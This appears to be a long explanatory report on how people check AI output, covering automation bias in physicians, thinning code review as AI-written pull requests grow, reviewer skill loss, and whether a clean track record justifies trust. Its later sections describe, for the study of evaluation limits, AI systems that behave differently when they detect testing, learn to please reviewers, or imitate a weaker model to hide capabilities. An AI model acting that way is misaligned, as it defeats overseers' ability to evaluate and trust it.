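Physicians' success at catching errors in AI-written text also varies. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists reported clinically significant invented statements in 6.5% of an AI system's responses, and the researchers found that cardiologists overseeing the system identified most such errors. But the 6.5% comes from the cardiologists' own reports, so it can't include errors that all of them missed. According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), when Biro and colleagues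 planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients, the physicians reviewing the messages caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors. Planted errors give a better measure of what people miss, though they may be subtler or cruder than real ones.

Showing doctors the AI's sources helps them on average, but it can mislead them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions alone. The physicians then looked at a language model's answer with its citations, judged whether the citations supported it, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

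When the physicians had been right and the AI was wrong, those who saw no support for the AI's answer in its citations kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought at least one citation supported the AI's answer kept their own in only 8 of 23. This second group had checked the citations, and the check had reassured them about a wrong answer. The comparison isn't randomised, so physicians who already leaned towards the AI's answer may have been readier to see support for it.

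Even so, physicians did better on average when they trusted AI answers that seemed well supported by citations. Following those answers led them to correct 93 wrong answers and abandon 15 right ones.

### When is a check worth its cost?

Someone who checks less when a system improves may simply be weighing costs and benefits. Checking an output pays if

> error rate × chance of detection × loss from an undetected error > cost of checking.

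Suppose reviewing a function takes 20 minutes and catches 80% of faults, and each fault that gets through costs ten hours to deal with later. If 10% of functions are faulty, a review saves an average of 0.10 × 0.80 × 600 = 48 minutes, so it is well worth doing. If the model improves until only 1% are faulty, the same review saves 4.8 minutes and costs 20. The reviewer should stop reviewing every function, unless a fault would cost 100 hours instead of ten, in which case the saving is back to 48 minutes. (The formula leaves out the cost of mistakenly rejecting good code, which would make checking slightly less attractive.)

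*Counting the Bandages* (2026) applies this reasoning to an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, checking AI-drafted summaries of company accounts. Looking up a line in the accounts took 3 minutes, and each missed error lost ten hours. Nine lookups caught every planted error, so a full check took 27 minutes and saved time over no checking only if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error (27 minutes out of 600). A single lookup caught 32% of the errors, about twice as many as a random lookup would have, because the reviewer was fairly good at choosing where to look.

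On those figures, a single lookup saves more time than it takes once the error rate exceeds about 1.6%. If 3% of drafts are wrong, a full check takes 27 minutes and saves 18 on average, while one well-chosen lookup takes 3 and saves nearly 6. The 32% rests on only 25 faulty drafts, and results from an AI reviewer aren't direct evidence about people. But the arithmetic applies to anyone who can guess where the errors are likely to be. As the error rate falls, checking a little can remain the best policy over a wide range of rates.

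Ibrahim and colleagues similarly describe people as deciding whether to rely on AI by weighing how likely the system is to be right, how likely they are to be right themselves, and what is at stake. When a task demands more time and attention than people have, they may accept the output unchecked.

Some of what psychologists call complacency may be a sensible choice to check only some of a reliable system's outputs. A missed failure doesn't prove that someone checked too little, because even a sensible amount of checking will miss some failures. To show that people check too little, researchers have to show that more checking would have been worth the extra time and effort.

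If participants in the flight experiments neglected the gauges in order to steer better, their steering should have improved. Skitka's students with the aid did not steer significantly better than those without it, and they found the work just as difficult. In the 1992 experiment, people in the variable condition caught many more failures than people in the constant condition, with no significant loss in steering or fuel management. The constant group seems to have gained nothing measurable by checking less. Experiments this small could easily miss a modest gain, and the students had little to lose, but the results are hard to explain as an efficient use of attention.

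### How people misjudge the error rate and the stakes

Weighing the effort of checking against the harm from missed errors helps only if people's estimates are roughly right. The physicians in Pakistan had no reason to expect errors in half their cases. Given what they believed, it could have been quite reasonable to check the AI as little as they would check a good assistant, but this still led to wrong diagnoses. In a follow-up trial with 72 physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, those who saw reliability ratings for the AI's recommendations scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who didn't.

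At work, reviewers mostly estimate the error rate from the faults they find, and that estimate falls when they check less. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs reviewed | 100 | 800 |
| Share that are faulty | 10% | 1% |
| Faulty outputs | 10 | 8 |
| Share of faults that reviewers catch | 80% | 30% |
| Faults caught | 8 | 2.4 |
| Faults that get through | 2 | 5.6 |

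The system is now ten times more accurate, and each approved output is less likely to contain a fault. But the team produces eight times as many outputs, and more faults get through in total. If reviewers had continued to catch 80% of faults, only 1.6 would have got through, so the total rises in this example only because volume grew and checking also weakened.

If reviewers assume that the 2.4 faults they catch are the only ones, they will put the error rate at 0.3%, when it is really 1%. That low estimate seems to justify checking even less, which will lower the estimate again. A visible failure can interrupt this cycle, as one seemed to do for a while in the coding-agent experiment, but silent defects cause no visible failure.

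Weak checking of everything is also a poor use of time. At 20 minutes each, reviewing all 800 outputs takes 267 hours, while catching 2.4 faults saves only 24 hours, at ten hours per fault. If the team could instead pick out the 100 riskiest outputs, and these contained half of the faults, reviewing them as carefully as before would catch 3.2 faults in 33 hours. But the team would need to know which outputs are riskiest, and people who have stopped looking closely at a system's work have little basis for judging that.

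The stakes are also easy to misjudge, partly because the person who saves the 20 minutes is often not the one harmed by the fault. If a programmer approves the month function for a pension system without checking it, pensioners get the wrong payment in 2100. The programmer's own loss in the formula is close to zero, so skipping the check is rational for them even if they know the error rate exactly.

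## What happens to review when AI output grows faster than review time?

Even programmers who want to check everything have limited hours. Suppose a team spends 50 hours a week reviewing 100 pull requests, half an hour on each. If AI helps the team write 300 a week and review time stays the same, they can spend ten minutes on each, let a queue build up, reject more, or merge some without reading them. Records from companies and open-source projects contain examples of all four.

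### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company gave its engineers a year to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks the results using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

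AI may not explain all of this increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI tools, and allowed for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by about 1.5. The true effect could be larger, because this method can't count improvements in AI that reached all the developers at once. Developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller requests, since the median request grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

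The company's total volume of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many requests to deal with, and the requests were longer. This is how review changed over the period:

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
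| A review in which a person wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Only a silent approval by a person | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

People were probably doing more careful reviewing in total than before, even though the share of pull requests they commented on fell. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 in April 2026. If the earlier shares in the table also hold for early 2025, the number that got a written comment from a person rose from 39 to about 65, while the number that got none rose from 61 to about 245.

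A silent approval can mean that a reviewer read a change carefully and found nothing wrong, or that they barely looked at it. He and colleagues couldn't distinguish the two cases. But the median reviewer commented on about three requests a month throughout, while the number they approved silently roughly doubled, which is what we'd expect if reviewers were skimming the extra work.

A queue also built up. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of requests that got a human comment took more than about 63 hours from the first saved change to the merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. Delays across all requests also rose, but then fell because the company sent fewer requests through the slower review with human comments. Towards the end of the period, it began merging some requests with AI review and automatic approval.

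Review became thinner across the whole company, and reviewers were no more lenient towards AI-written code than other code. He and colleagues compared requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, and those with the company's "created by AI" label were just as likely to get a human review. The labelled requests also drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to merge once a person had started reviewing them.

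That could have been a reasonable choice, since reading a small change may take more effort than it saves when a mistake would do little harm. But He and colleagues did not measure how risky each change was, so we don't know whether the company skipped the low-risk ones.

### Why a low revert rate is weak evidence

At this company, the share of pull requests that were reverts, meaning they undid an earlier pull request, declined slightly. If thinner review had let many more faults through, developers might have had to revert more of their changes.

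This is only partly reassuring, because a fault leads to a revert only if somebody notices it, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of patching it. Suppose 2% of changes are faulty and half of those are reverted, so the revert rate is 1%. If the share of faulty changes doubles to 4% but only a quarter of those are reverted, the rate is still 1%. When fewer people read the code, faults could easily become both more common and less likely to be reverted. Some faults also take a long time to cause trouble. Someone who merged the month function without the century rule would have no reason to revert it before February 2100.

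Rapid growth also makes the revert rate look lower than it is. Suppose a company reverts 2% of its changes, always three months after merging them. If it merges 1,000 changes in January and 2,000 in April, it reverts 20 of January's changes in April, which is only 1% of the number merged that month.

Developers may also prefer to repair a fault with a new fix rather than a revert, especially if AI can write the fix in minutes. By a less cautious estimate than the one above, AI use multiplied each developer's pull requests by 1.8, their reverts by 1.4 and their bug fixes by 2.6. The extra bug fixes could be for new faults in AI-written code or for old faults that developers now had time to fix. The study by He and colleagues didn't have the records to find out which.

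The study found that in the week after merging a request with the AI label, authors were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the codebase than after merging another request. They were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, so they may have been busier. The check is rather coarse because authors opened a bug fix within a week of about 45% of requests anyway, and the data didn't include which files each fix changed.

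He and his colleagues read this as "evidence against a sudden drop in quality", which seems right. A wave of obvious breakages would probably have shown up in the reverts, but a slow build-up of defects that go unnoticed would not. To look for silent defects, the company could give experts plenty of time to review random samples of changes merged before and after the surge, then compare how many faults they find in each.

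### Fewer comments on more code

Evidence from one company doesn't show how common this is. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) measured human review in 2,135 public code repositories belonging to 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared early 2024, before coding agents were in common use, with October 2025 to June 2026. They also separated 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter, which suggests heavy automation.

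| Merged pull requests | Share reviewed by a person | Human comments per 1,000 lines, where a person reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accounts, early 2024 | 77% | 4.0 |
| Ordinary accounts, no trace of AI, June 2026 | 79% | 1.8 |
| Ordinary accounts, trace of AI, June 2026 | 71% | 1.4 |
| High-volume accounts, early 2024 | 49% | 1.8 |
| High-volume accounts, June 2026 | 20% | 0.8 |

People reviewed pull requests with a trace of AI less often than others, typically by about eight percentage points. But these figures count every pull request equally, so a few very busy repositories can dominate them. Bodkin and colleagues also weighted each repository by its number of regular contributors, to reflect what happens in a typical contributor's project. The gap then disappeared, and in June 2026 the review rate was 78% for both groups. The gap seems to come from repositories that merge many pull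 requests for the number of people they have.

The comparison is also less clear because AI use often leaves no trace. Bodkin and colleagues found signs of it, such as a line that a coding tool adds to its work, in about 17% of pull requests by spring 2026. Many of the rest must also contain AI-written code, which may partly explain why comments on the two groups fell to similar levels.

Comments per line fell by more than half, but comments per request fell much less because requests grew longer. The average reviewed request from an ordinary account was about 370 lines long in early 2024. By June 2026, it was about 600 lines without a trace of AI and about 770 with one. Multiplying these lengths by the comment rates gives about 1.4 comments per reviewed request in early 2024 and 1.1 in June 2026, with or without a trace of AI. The line counts include automatically generated files, so some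 of the extra lines may not have needed comments.

The share of high-volume accounts' requests that a person reviewed has been below 30% since February 2026. Bodkin and colleagues chose these accounts only by how much they merged and didn't check whether they used AI. Much of the fall in review comes from repositories that weren't active throughout the study. In consistently active repositories, people still reviewed 44% of these accounts' requests in June 2026. But the accounts matter more than they used to, because their share of all merged requests rose from 4.7% in early 2024 to 15.2% in the spring of 2026.

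Automated reviewers can help clear the review queue. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* analyses 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 GitHub projects that moved from purely human review to review with AI. Decisions came faster when agents took part, both in projects that adopted AI reviewers gradually and in those that quickly adopted AI agents, but review quality didn't improve. These findings are associations, and teams may well send their easier changes to the agents.

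Open-source maintainers can also turn work away. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) describe a study of 294 repositories by Afroz and colleagues. After AI-generated contributions became common, projects merged about 18% fewer of the requests from one-time contributors than the researchers would otherwise have expected. Some of the unmerged requests were probably poor, but a maintainer without time to check may also reject good work from a newcomer.

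### Why more code doesn't mean much more software

If review and other human work slow down releases, we'd expect AI to increase the code people write much more than the software they release. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found this pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. Tools that complete a line as the programmer types raised the number of commits (individual changes saved to a project) by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. Releases rose by only about 30%.

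Demirer and colleagues explain this with a "weak link" model, in which a shortage of human work limits the whole process. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25. When this number is below 1, no amount of one can fully make up for a lack of the other. In the standard formula, with equal weights for coding and human work, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

> output = (½ × coding⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

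where every quantity starts at 1. If coding rises by 180%, to 2.8, and human work stays at 1, output rises to 1.24. Even with unlimited coding, it could never exceed 1.26. The equal weights are only for illustration, but they show how nearly tripling one part of the work can add just a quarter to the result.

The human work in this model also includes deciding what to build, talking to customers and preparing releases, so we can't conclude that review is the main obstacle. Demand may be another limit. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total use.

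### Review inside the AI companies

Companies that build coding agents are among their heaviest users. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May. A typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it counts lines and not their value, but someone still has to decide whether to accept those lines.

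Anthropic calls human review a new bottleneck. It used the same word earlier in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, which announced an automated review product and reported that customers were skimming many pull requests. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they can merge.

Anthropic looked back at the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot site, and found that an automated review of every change would have caught roughly a third of them before they reached users. This is good evidence for adding such a reviewer, because all of these bugs had got past the checks in place at the time. It's much weaker evidence for replacing human reviewers, because the sample leaves out every bug they caught, and we don't know how many of those the automated reviewer would have missed. The sample also leaves out faults that never caused an incident,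 and Anthropic doesn't say how many false alarms the reviewer would have raised.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. If researchers did nothing but check this work, they would have about 19 minutes for each hour of it. That could be enough, because an agent can spend an hour on something that takes a minute to check. But researchers have other things to do, and the heaviest users run far more agents than the average.

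At OpenAI, people still intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. But they didn't necessarily read the code, because a researcher can see that a result looks wrong and ask the agent to try again without opening a file.

Two OpenAI researchers have said publicly that they've largely stopped reading code. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." The other, who posts under the name roon, wrote that there was "really no choice" but to have one copy of the company's Astra model read what another had produced, and that people had still been reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. These remarks show that the practice exists at a leading laboratory, but not how common it is there. Bodkin and colleagues want auditors to question staff about such work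 to see whether anyone understands it.

### What happens to the skill of reviewing

More review time would help only if reviewers can still judge the work. Someone who hands most of their programming to AI might become worse at judging code, or never become good at it.

The better evidence concerns learners. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), which Bodkin and colleagues summarise, Shen and Tamkin ran randomised experiments with developers learning an unfamiliar programming library (a collection of ready-made code). Using AI impaired the developers' understanding of the concepts and their ability to read and debug code, and on average it didn't make them significantly more efficient.

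Reviewers need to be able to read and debug code. A developer who learned a library this way might produce working code with it but be unable to tell when an agent has misused it. Kosmyna and colleagues found something similar in a 2025 study of essay writing, in which people who relied on a language model remembered less of their essays and felt less ownership of them.

An experiment with learners can't show whether experienced programmers lose skills they already have. Bainbridge's argument that people lose skills they stop practising makes it plausible. Some engineers are getting less practice, including an Anthropic employee who said in the company's report that they hadn't written any code for about five months. But reading an agent's code is practice too, and someone who does it every day might get better at spotting the mistakes agents tend to make. That only helps if they actually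 read the code, and at the company He and colleagues studied, the median reviewer commented on no more requests than before. Researchers could test whether skills decline by asking experienced programmers to find planted defects, having half of them stop writing code by hand for six months, and then testing everyone again.

Experienced programmers can also lose track of a particular program without losing general skill. People get to know a codebase largely by writing and reviewing it, and that knowledge helps them see when a change will break something elsewhere. If nobody has read the last 200 changes closely, the next reviewer needs more time to understand the next one, and may not have that time. Another Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

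The effect on learners could eventually cause a shortage of reviewers too. In the coding-agent experiment, advanced programmers fixed more of the silent defects than beginners did. If AI makes beginners slower to become advanced, companies will have fewer people who can do this work in a few years, when there will probably be much more of it.

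## Is a good track record enough to trust a system nobody understands?

A team without time to read everything may rely instead on a system's track record, which can be strong evidence. One correct function is only weak evidence that a system is right 95% of the time rather than 60%, but twenty in a row raise the odds by a factor of about 9,800. Small differences between good systems are much harder to detect. A system must write about 3,300 correct functions in a row to raise the odds that it is right 99.99% of the time, rather than 99.9%, by a factor of 20.

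### Two definitions of justification

Durán prefers to justify belief in an output by the algorithm's reliability rather than by its internal steps. The opposing view, transparency, requires that someone has shown, directly or indirectly, which steps inside the algorithm led to the output, and that the person who believes the output has reasons to think those were the steps.

Durán calls the alternative computational reliabilism. On this view, a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. To count as reliable, the algorithm must give true outputs most of the time, and its developers must have specified, coded and maintained it using what Durán calls reliability indicators. These include technical performance (such as error rates on new data), the use of sound scientific concepts, and the results of debate and replication among other researchers.

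Researchers used the BenevolentAI system to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for COVID-19. A supporter of transparency would justify the suggestion by tracing how the system linked the drug to proteins that help the virus enter cells. A reliabilist would instead point to the system's performance, the methods behind it and the experts who helped build it.

Under computational reliabilism, a good track record is not enough. An earlier version of the theory, by Durán and Formanek, named four sources of reliability for computer simulations: a history of successful and unsuccessful use, checks on the software and its results, tests of whether the results hold when the model changes, and expert knowledge. Durán also describes reliability as a propensity to produce true outputs, which a record can only help people estimate.

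Other indicators can reveal problems before a system's track record does. The software of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses. Durán mentions inadequate testing, cryptic error messages and the lack of a backup safety mechanism, all of which a careful inspector could have found before anyone was hurt.

Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology* also argues that demanding transparency leads to a regress. An explanation of an output is itself a claim, and if every explanation needs another, the demand never ends. This is less of a problem when the explanation ends in something people can check for themselves, such as a line of code.

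### A face classifier with a high score

Durán's main example is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used more than 1,850 ID photos. About 1,120 showed people with no convictions, and the rest showed people whom the authorities had convicted or wanted for crimes. The network scored 0.954 on a standard measure called AUC, which Durán reads as classifying about 95% of the faces correctly. (Strictly, AUC is the chance that the network rates a random photo from the criminal group as more criminal than a random photo from the other group.)

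Wu and Zhang also checked that the network hadn't memorised the photos. When they assigned the labels at random and retrained it, its accuracy fell to 48%, about the same as guessing.

Durán argues that this accuracy does nothing to justify the belief that a particular person is a criminal. What counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, and no accepted science connects it with the distance between someone's eyes. Durán thinks transparency wouldn't help either, because the features that produced a label can't also justify it.

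That last point seems too strong, because seeing the steps can sometimes discredit an output even if it can't justify one. If researchers looked inside the network and found that it was responding to shirt collars, they would have good reason not to believe its output. Durán concedes in a footnote that an explanation tool might show that a network was ignoring everything scientifically relevant.

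The example is also awkward for Durán's own definition. If the network was right on 95% of the faces, its outputs were true most of the time. The indicators therefore have to help us judge whether a good score is evidence of accuracy outside the test.

Even taken at face value, the 95% accuracy might mean very little in this case. Nearly 40% of the photos showed people in the criminal group. Suppose the network is right about 95% of criminals and 95% of everyone else, and the police use it on 10,000 people, of whom only 100 are criminals. It will correctly label 95 of the criminals but wrongly label 495 other people, so 84% of the people it picks out will be innocent.

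Knowing that a system is right "most of the time" is also not enough to guide a decision. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that people can assess reliability only by considering who is involved and what is ethically at stake. A date function that is right 99.9% of the time could be good enough for a party planner but unacceptable for a pension fund.

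### Why medicine is a tempting comparison

Doctors have long used treatments nobody could explain. They prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still unsure why lithium steadies moods. They have also relied on explanations that were wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that it did not.

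Some people conclude that accuracy matters more than explanation, and that preferring a less accurate system because people can understand it is a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) defend interpretable systems against this charge in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*. They argue in part that clinicians may prefer such systems to more accurate black boxes, and that an accurate system won't help patients if their doctors don't use it.

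The history of medicine supports careful testing more strongly than it supports trusting an informal record. A clinical trial compares patients who get a treatment with similar patients who don't, and measures an outcome such as survival. Few teams do anything like this with the code they merge. A drug also stays the same from year to year, whereas the models Epoch AI tested in November were already newer than those it had tested in October.

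A medical system's good track record also applies only to the question it was tested on. Researchers trained a neural network to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and it rated people with asthma as less likely to die. The prediction was accurate because hospitals sent asthma patients straight to intensive care. But a hospital that used the network to decide who could safely go home would have endangered those patients.

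Even a direct comparison between a system and a doctor can be ambiguous. Durán's approach suggests deferring to whichever is more reliable, but *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) points out that this can depend on the level at which they are compared. A system might diagnose a disease better than the average doctor, but be worse than a particular specialist at diagnosing it in children.

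### Do we hold machines to a stricter standard than people?

We can't inspect how people reach decisions either. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) worry that critics hold machines to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. A loan officer may be swayed by an applicant's clothes and then give a more respectable reason for the decision. They don't object to asking AI systems for explanations, but they think those explanations should resemble the reasons people give each other rather than describe the system's internal workings.

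There is good evidence that people can be wrong about their own reasons. In an experiment by Johansson and colleagues, participants chose the more attractive of two faces. The experimenter then secretly handed them the other photo and asked why they had chosen it. Most didn't notice the switch and sincerely explained a choice they had never made.

*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022) discusses this experiment but argues that people and machines still aren't equally opaque. When people give a reason, they often commit themselves to acting on it. A programmer who tells a colleague "I always subtract refunds separately" then has a motive to keep doing so, which makes the programmer more predictable. Peters argues that AI explanation systems lack this link between giving a reason and acting on it later. This is less clearly true of current language models, because a reason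 the model writes early in a session becomes part of the input for its later output. But unless someone saves that reason, the next session starts without it.

We also usually know roughly what a human colleague is trying to do. A programmer who writes a billing function for a gym knows what a gym is, and normally wants its members to pay the right amount. In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill argues that the hidden processes behind human decisions are fairly stable and similar from person to person, while those in AI systems vary widely and change fast. A system could therefore give reasons as good as a person's and still do something no person would. People can have bad intentions too, but we have thousands of years of experience with how people go wrong. Hill allows that the difference might disappear if there were only one kind of AI, which changed slowly and which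 people had watched for a long time.

Humans and AI models also differ in accountability. Peters cites Maclure's argument that courts, professional rules and other institutions make up for some of the limits of individual human judgement. A programmer who keeps approving bad code can lose a job or a reputation. A model can't, although the company that sells it can lose customers or a lawsuit. Koskinen argues that nobody can take appropriate responsibility for the workings of an opaque AI system, which would make it hard to trust science that relies on one. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, disagrees, partly because human thinking is opaque too.

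People also tend to make different mistakes from one another. Suppose a thousand programmers each write a month function, and each has an independent 5% chance of forgetting the century rule. About 50 of the functions will be wrong. If a thousand companies instead get identical code from the same model, with a 5% chance that the code is wrong, the expected number of faulty functions is still 50, but the actual number will be either 0 or 1,000. Real models vary their answers more than this, but two companies may still learn less from comparing dates if both used the same model.

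### How much does a clean record show?

Suppose a certain fault occurs in a fraction e of a system's outputs, and each output is an independent trial. One output is free of the fault with probability 1 − e, so the probability that m outputs are all free of it is

> (1 − e)^m

If a fault affects a fraction e of outputs, the probability that m independent trials all miss it is (1 − e)^m. To exclude the fault with 95% confidence, testers need enough clean trials to bring this probability down to 5%. That takes m = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − e) trials, or about 3/e when e is small. A fault that affects 1 output in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 clean trials to exclude. At 20 minutes per review, this would be 10,000 hours of work, or about five years for one full-time reviewer.

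That assumes reviewers notice every fault. In the experiment with coding agents, people caught only 39% of the silent defects. If reviewers catch faults at that rate, the probability of a record that looks clean rises to (1 − 0.39e)^m, and ruling out the same fault takes about 77,000 trials.

| How often the fault occurs | Clean trials needed if reviewers catch every fault | Clean trials needed if they catch 39% |
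|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 outputs | 300 | 770 |
| 1 in 1,000 outputs | 3,000 | 7,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 outputs | 30,000 | 77,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 outputs | 3 million | 7.7 million |

Some faults are much harder to catch. Only 1 participant in 12 fixed the function whose fault was the extra character in `<=`. If reviewers caught a fault at that rate, it would take about 360,000 apparently clean trials to rule out one that occurs once in 10,000 trials. If reviewers can't recognise a fault at all, no number of approvals will rule it out.

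If careful reviewers find nothing wrong in m trials, the fault rate could still be as high as about 3/m. For example, a team that thoroughly checks 100 functions and finds no faults can rule out fault rates above about 3%, but not a rate of 1%.

"95% confidence" here means that if the fault rate were that high, a record this clean would occur only one time in 20. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is lower, because that chance also depends on what people knew beforehand, for instance from Durán's other indicators.

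The trials also have to be independent, and at work they often aren't. A thousand requests for nearly identical date functions provide much less evidence than a thousand different tasks. When the developer releases a new version of the model, the old record is only indirect evidence about the new version. A team that reviews 100 outputs a week would need almost six years to collect 30,000 trials, and few models stay in use that long.

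### Why use can differ from testing

Testers can also collect a very long record and still learn nothing about a particular fault if the situations that reveal it never come up. The month function without the century rule could give billions of correct results before 2100, and none of them would be evidence that it handles February 2100 correctly.

Moving a system to a new place can make its track record as unreliable as the passage of time can. Durán describes IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments and reportedly did well in the United States. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to the local doctors' best judgement. The doctors may not always have been right, but the American record was clearly a poor guide to what would happen elsewhere.

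Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car that rarely encounters snow in testing but belongs to someone who drives in it almost every day. He also calculates how far tests can mislead people in such cases. Imagine two systems that behave identically except on certain inputs, which Srivastava calls triggers. Snowy roads could be triggers. One system handles them safely and the other doesn't. Testers try one of the systems on randomly chosen inputs, see only what it does, and estimate its average loss in real use, on a scale from 0 to 1. Whatever method they use, their average error for at least one of the two systems will be at least

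> (dL/4)(1 − e)^m

The symbols mean:

- m is the number of test inputs
- e is the probability that a test input is a trigger
- d is the probability that an input in real use is a trigger
- L is the difference between the unsafe system's average loss on triggers and its average loss on other inputs

Suppose triggers make up 1 in 10,000 test inputs but half of the inputs in real use, so e = 0.0001 and d = 0.5. Let L = 1, so the unsafe system always fails on triggers and never fails otherwise. With m = 1,000 tests, the chance that no trigger appears is about 0.905, and the bound is 0.125 × 0.905, or about 0.11. In real use, the safe system never fails and the unsafe one fails half the time, but testers will usually see 1,000 good results from either.

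Some error is unavoidable because, if no trigger appears, testers see the same results from both systems and have no basis for giving different estimates. The true losses differ by dL, so the errors for the two systems must add up to at least dL, an average of at least dL/2. Multiplying this by the chance that no trigger appears gives a lower bound of (dL/2)(1 − e)^m on the average error, or about 0.23 in the example. Srivastava's proof instead uses a yes-or-no decision about which system the testers have. This makes the published bound half as large, so it is correct but lower than it could be.

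More tests help only if some of them include triggers. In that case, Srivastava's bound falls to about 0.006 with 30,000 tests. If none include a trigger, the bound stays at 0.125 however many tests are run.

### Different systems with the same record

A track record can also fail to show what a system has learned to do. One coding agent might learn to write what users need, while another learns to write what reviewers will approve. If reviewers catch every fault, both agents will do equally well. They will differ only where reviewers miss faults, so a record based on those reviews won't show the difference.

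Statisticians call a property non-identifiable if different values of it would produce exactly the same data. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) applies this idea to tests of whether an AI system has the goals or values its developers intended. Its theorem assumes that the tests cover a limited set of situations and that the system can respond to signs that it is being tested. It also assumes that two different dispositions would produce the same behaviour throughout the tests but different behaviour elsewhere. Under these assumptions, we cannot determine from the test results which disposition the system has, and more tests of the same kind won't help.

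Even without deceiving anyone, the system may rely on a feature that all the tests share, such as tidy instructions, and do badly when real users write messy ones. Santos-Grueiro's theorem covers both this fragility and deliberate adaptation to tests, because the two can produce the same test results.

Similar reasoning applies to claims that a system cannot do something. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, argues that behavioural tests can establish a minimum for what a system can distinguish, but never a maximum. If a model consistently tells real court decisions from invented ones, testers know that it can. If it fails, it may be unable to tell them apart, or it may be imitating a weaker model's answers. Mahran proves that behavioural tests alone cannot detect such an imitation if it is exact.

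### What worst-case results mean for ordinary use

However, these are worst-case results. Srivastava's bound concerns two systems that look identical outside the triggers, and it doesn't show how often real systems are like that. Santos-Grueiro likewise says the theorem is not "a universal impossibility result", and that tests can still find failures and show how a system behaves under the conditions they cover.

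The numbers in the example were also unfavourable, because triggers were 5,000 times more common in use than in testing. If triggers are equally rare in both, so that d is also 0.0001, the bound falls from 0.11 to about 0.00002. Srivastava gives a separate bound, (eL/4)(1 − me), for testers who choose each input based on earlier results. With the original values of e, m and L, it is also about 0.00002. A low bound removes this reason to expect a bad estimate, but it doesn't guarantee an accurate one.

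For ordinary use, this suggests testing a system on the work it does. A team could give careful reviewers a random sample of finished outputs, which would contain about the same share of snowy roads, messy instructions or refunds as the team's real work. If reviewers who catch every fault find none in 300 outputs, the team can be about 95% confident that the fault rate in its current work is below 1%.

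Random selection after the fact also gives the system no way to know which outputs someone will check. Santos-Grueiro shows that a system's behaviour in tests and in real use can differ only as far as it has information about which situation it is in. If V is the largest difference in the probability of any action, and I is that information, then

> V ≤ √(2I)

This formula measures information in units where the result of a fair coin toss provides about 0.69. If a system's clues about whether it is being tested provide only 0.005, no action can be more than 10 percentage points more likely in use than in testing. With no clues, the system has to behave the same way in both.

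A random sample of 300 outputs can't rule out a fault that occurs once in 10,000. That risk may be acceptable if each fault takes an hour to fix, but not if one could stop a hospital's computers. The sample also can't cover situations that haven't arisen yet, such as February 2100, which will have 28 days even though 2100 is divisible by four.

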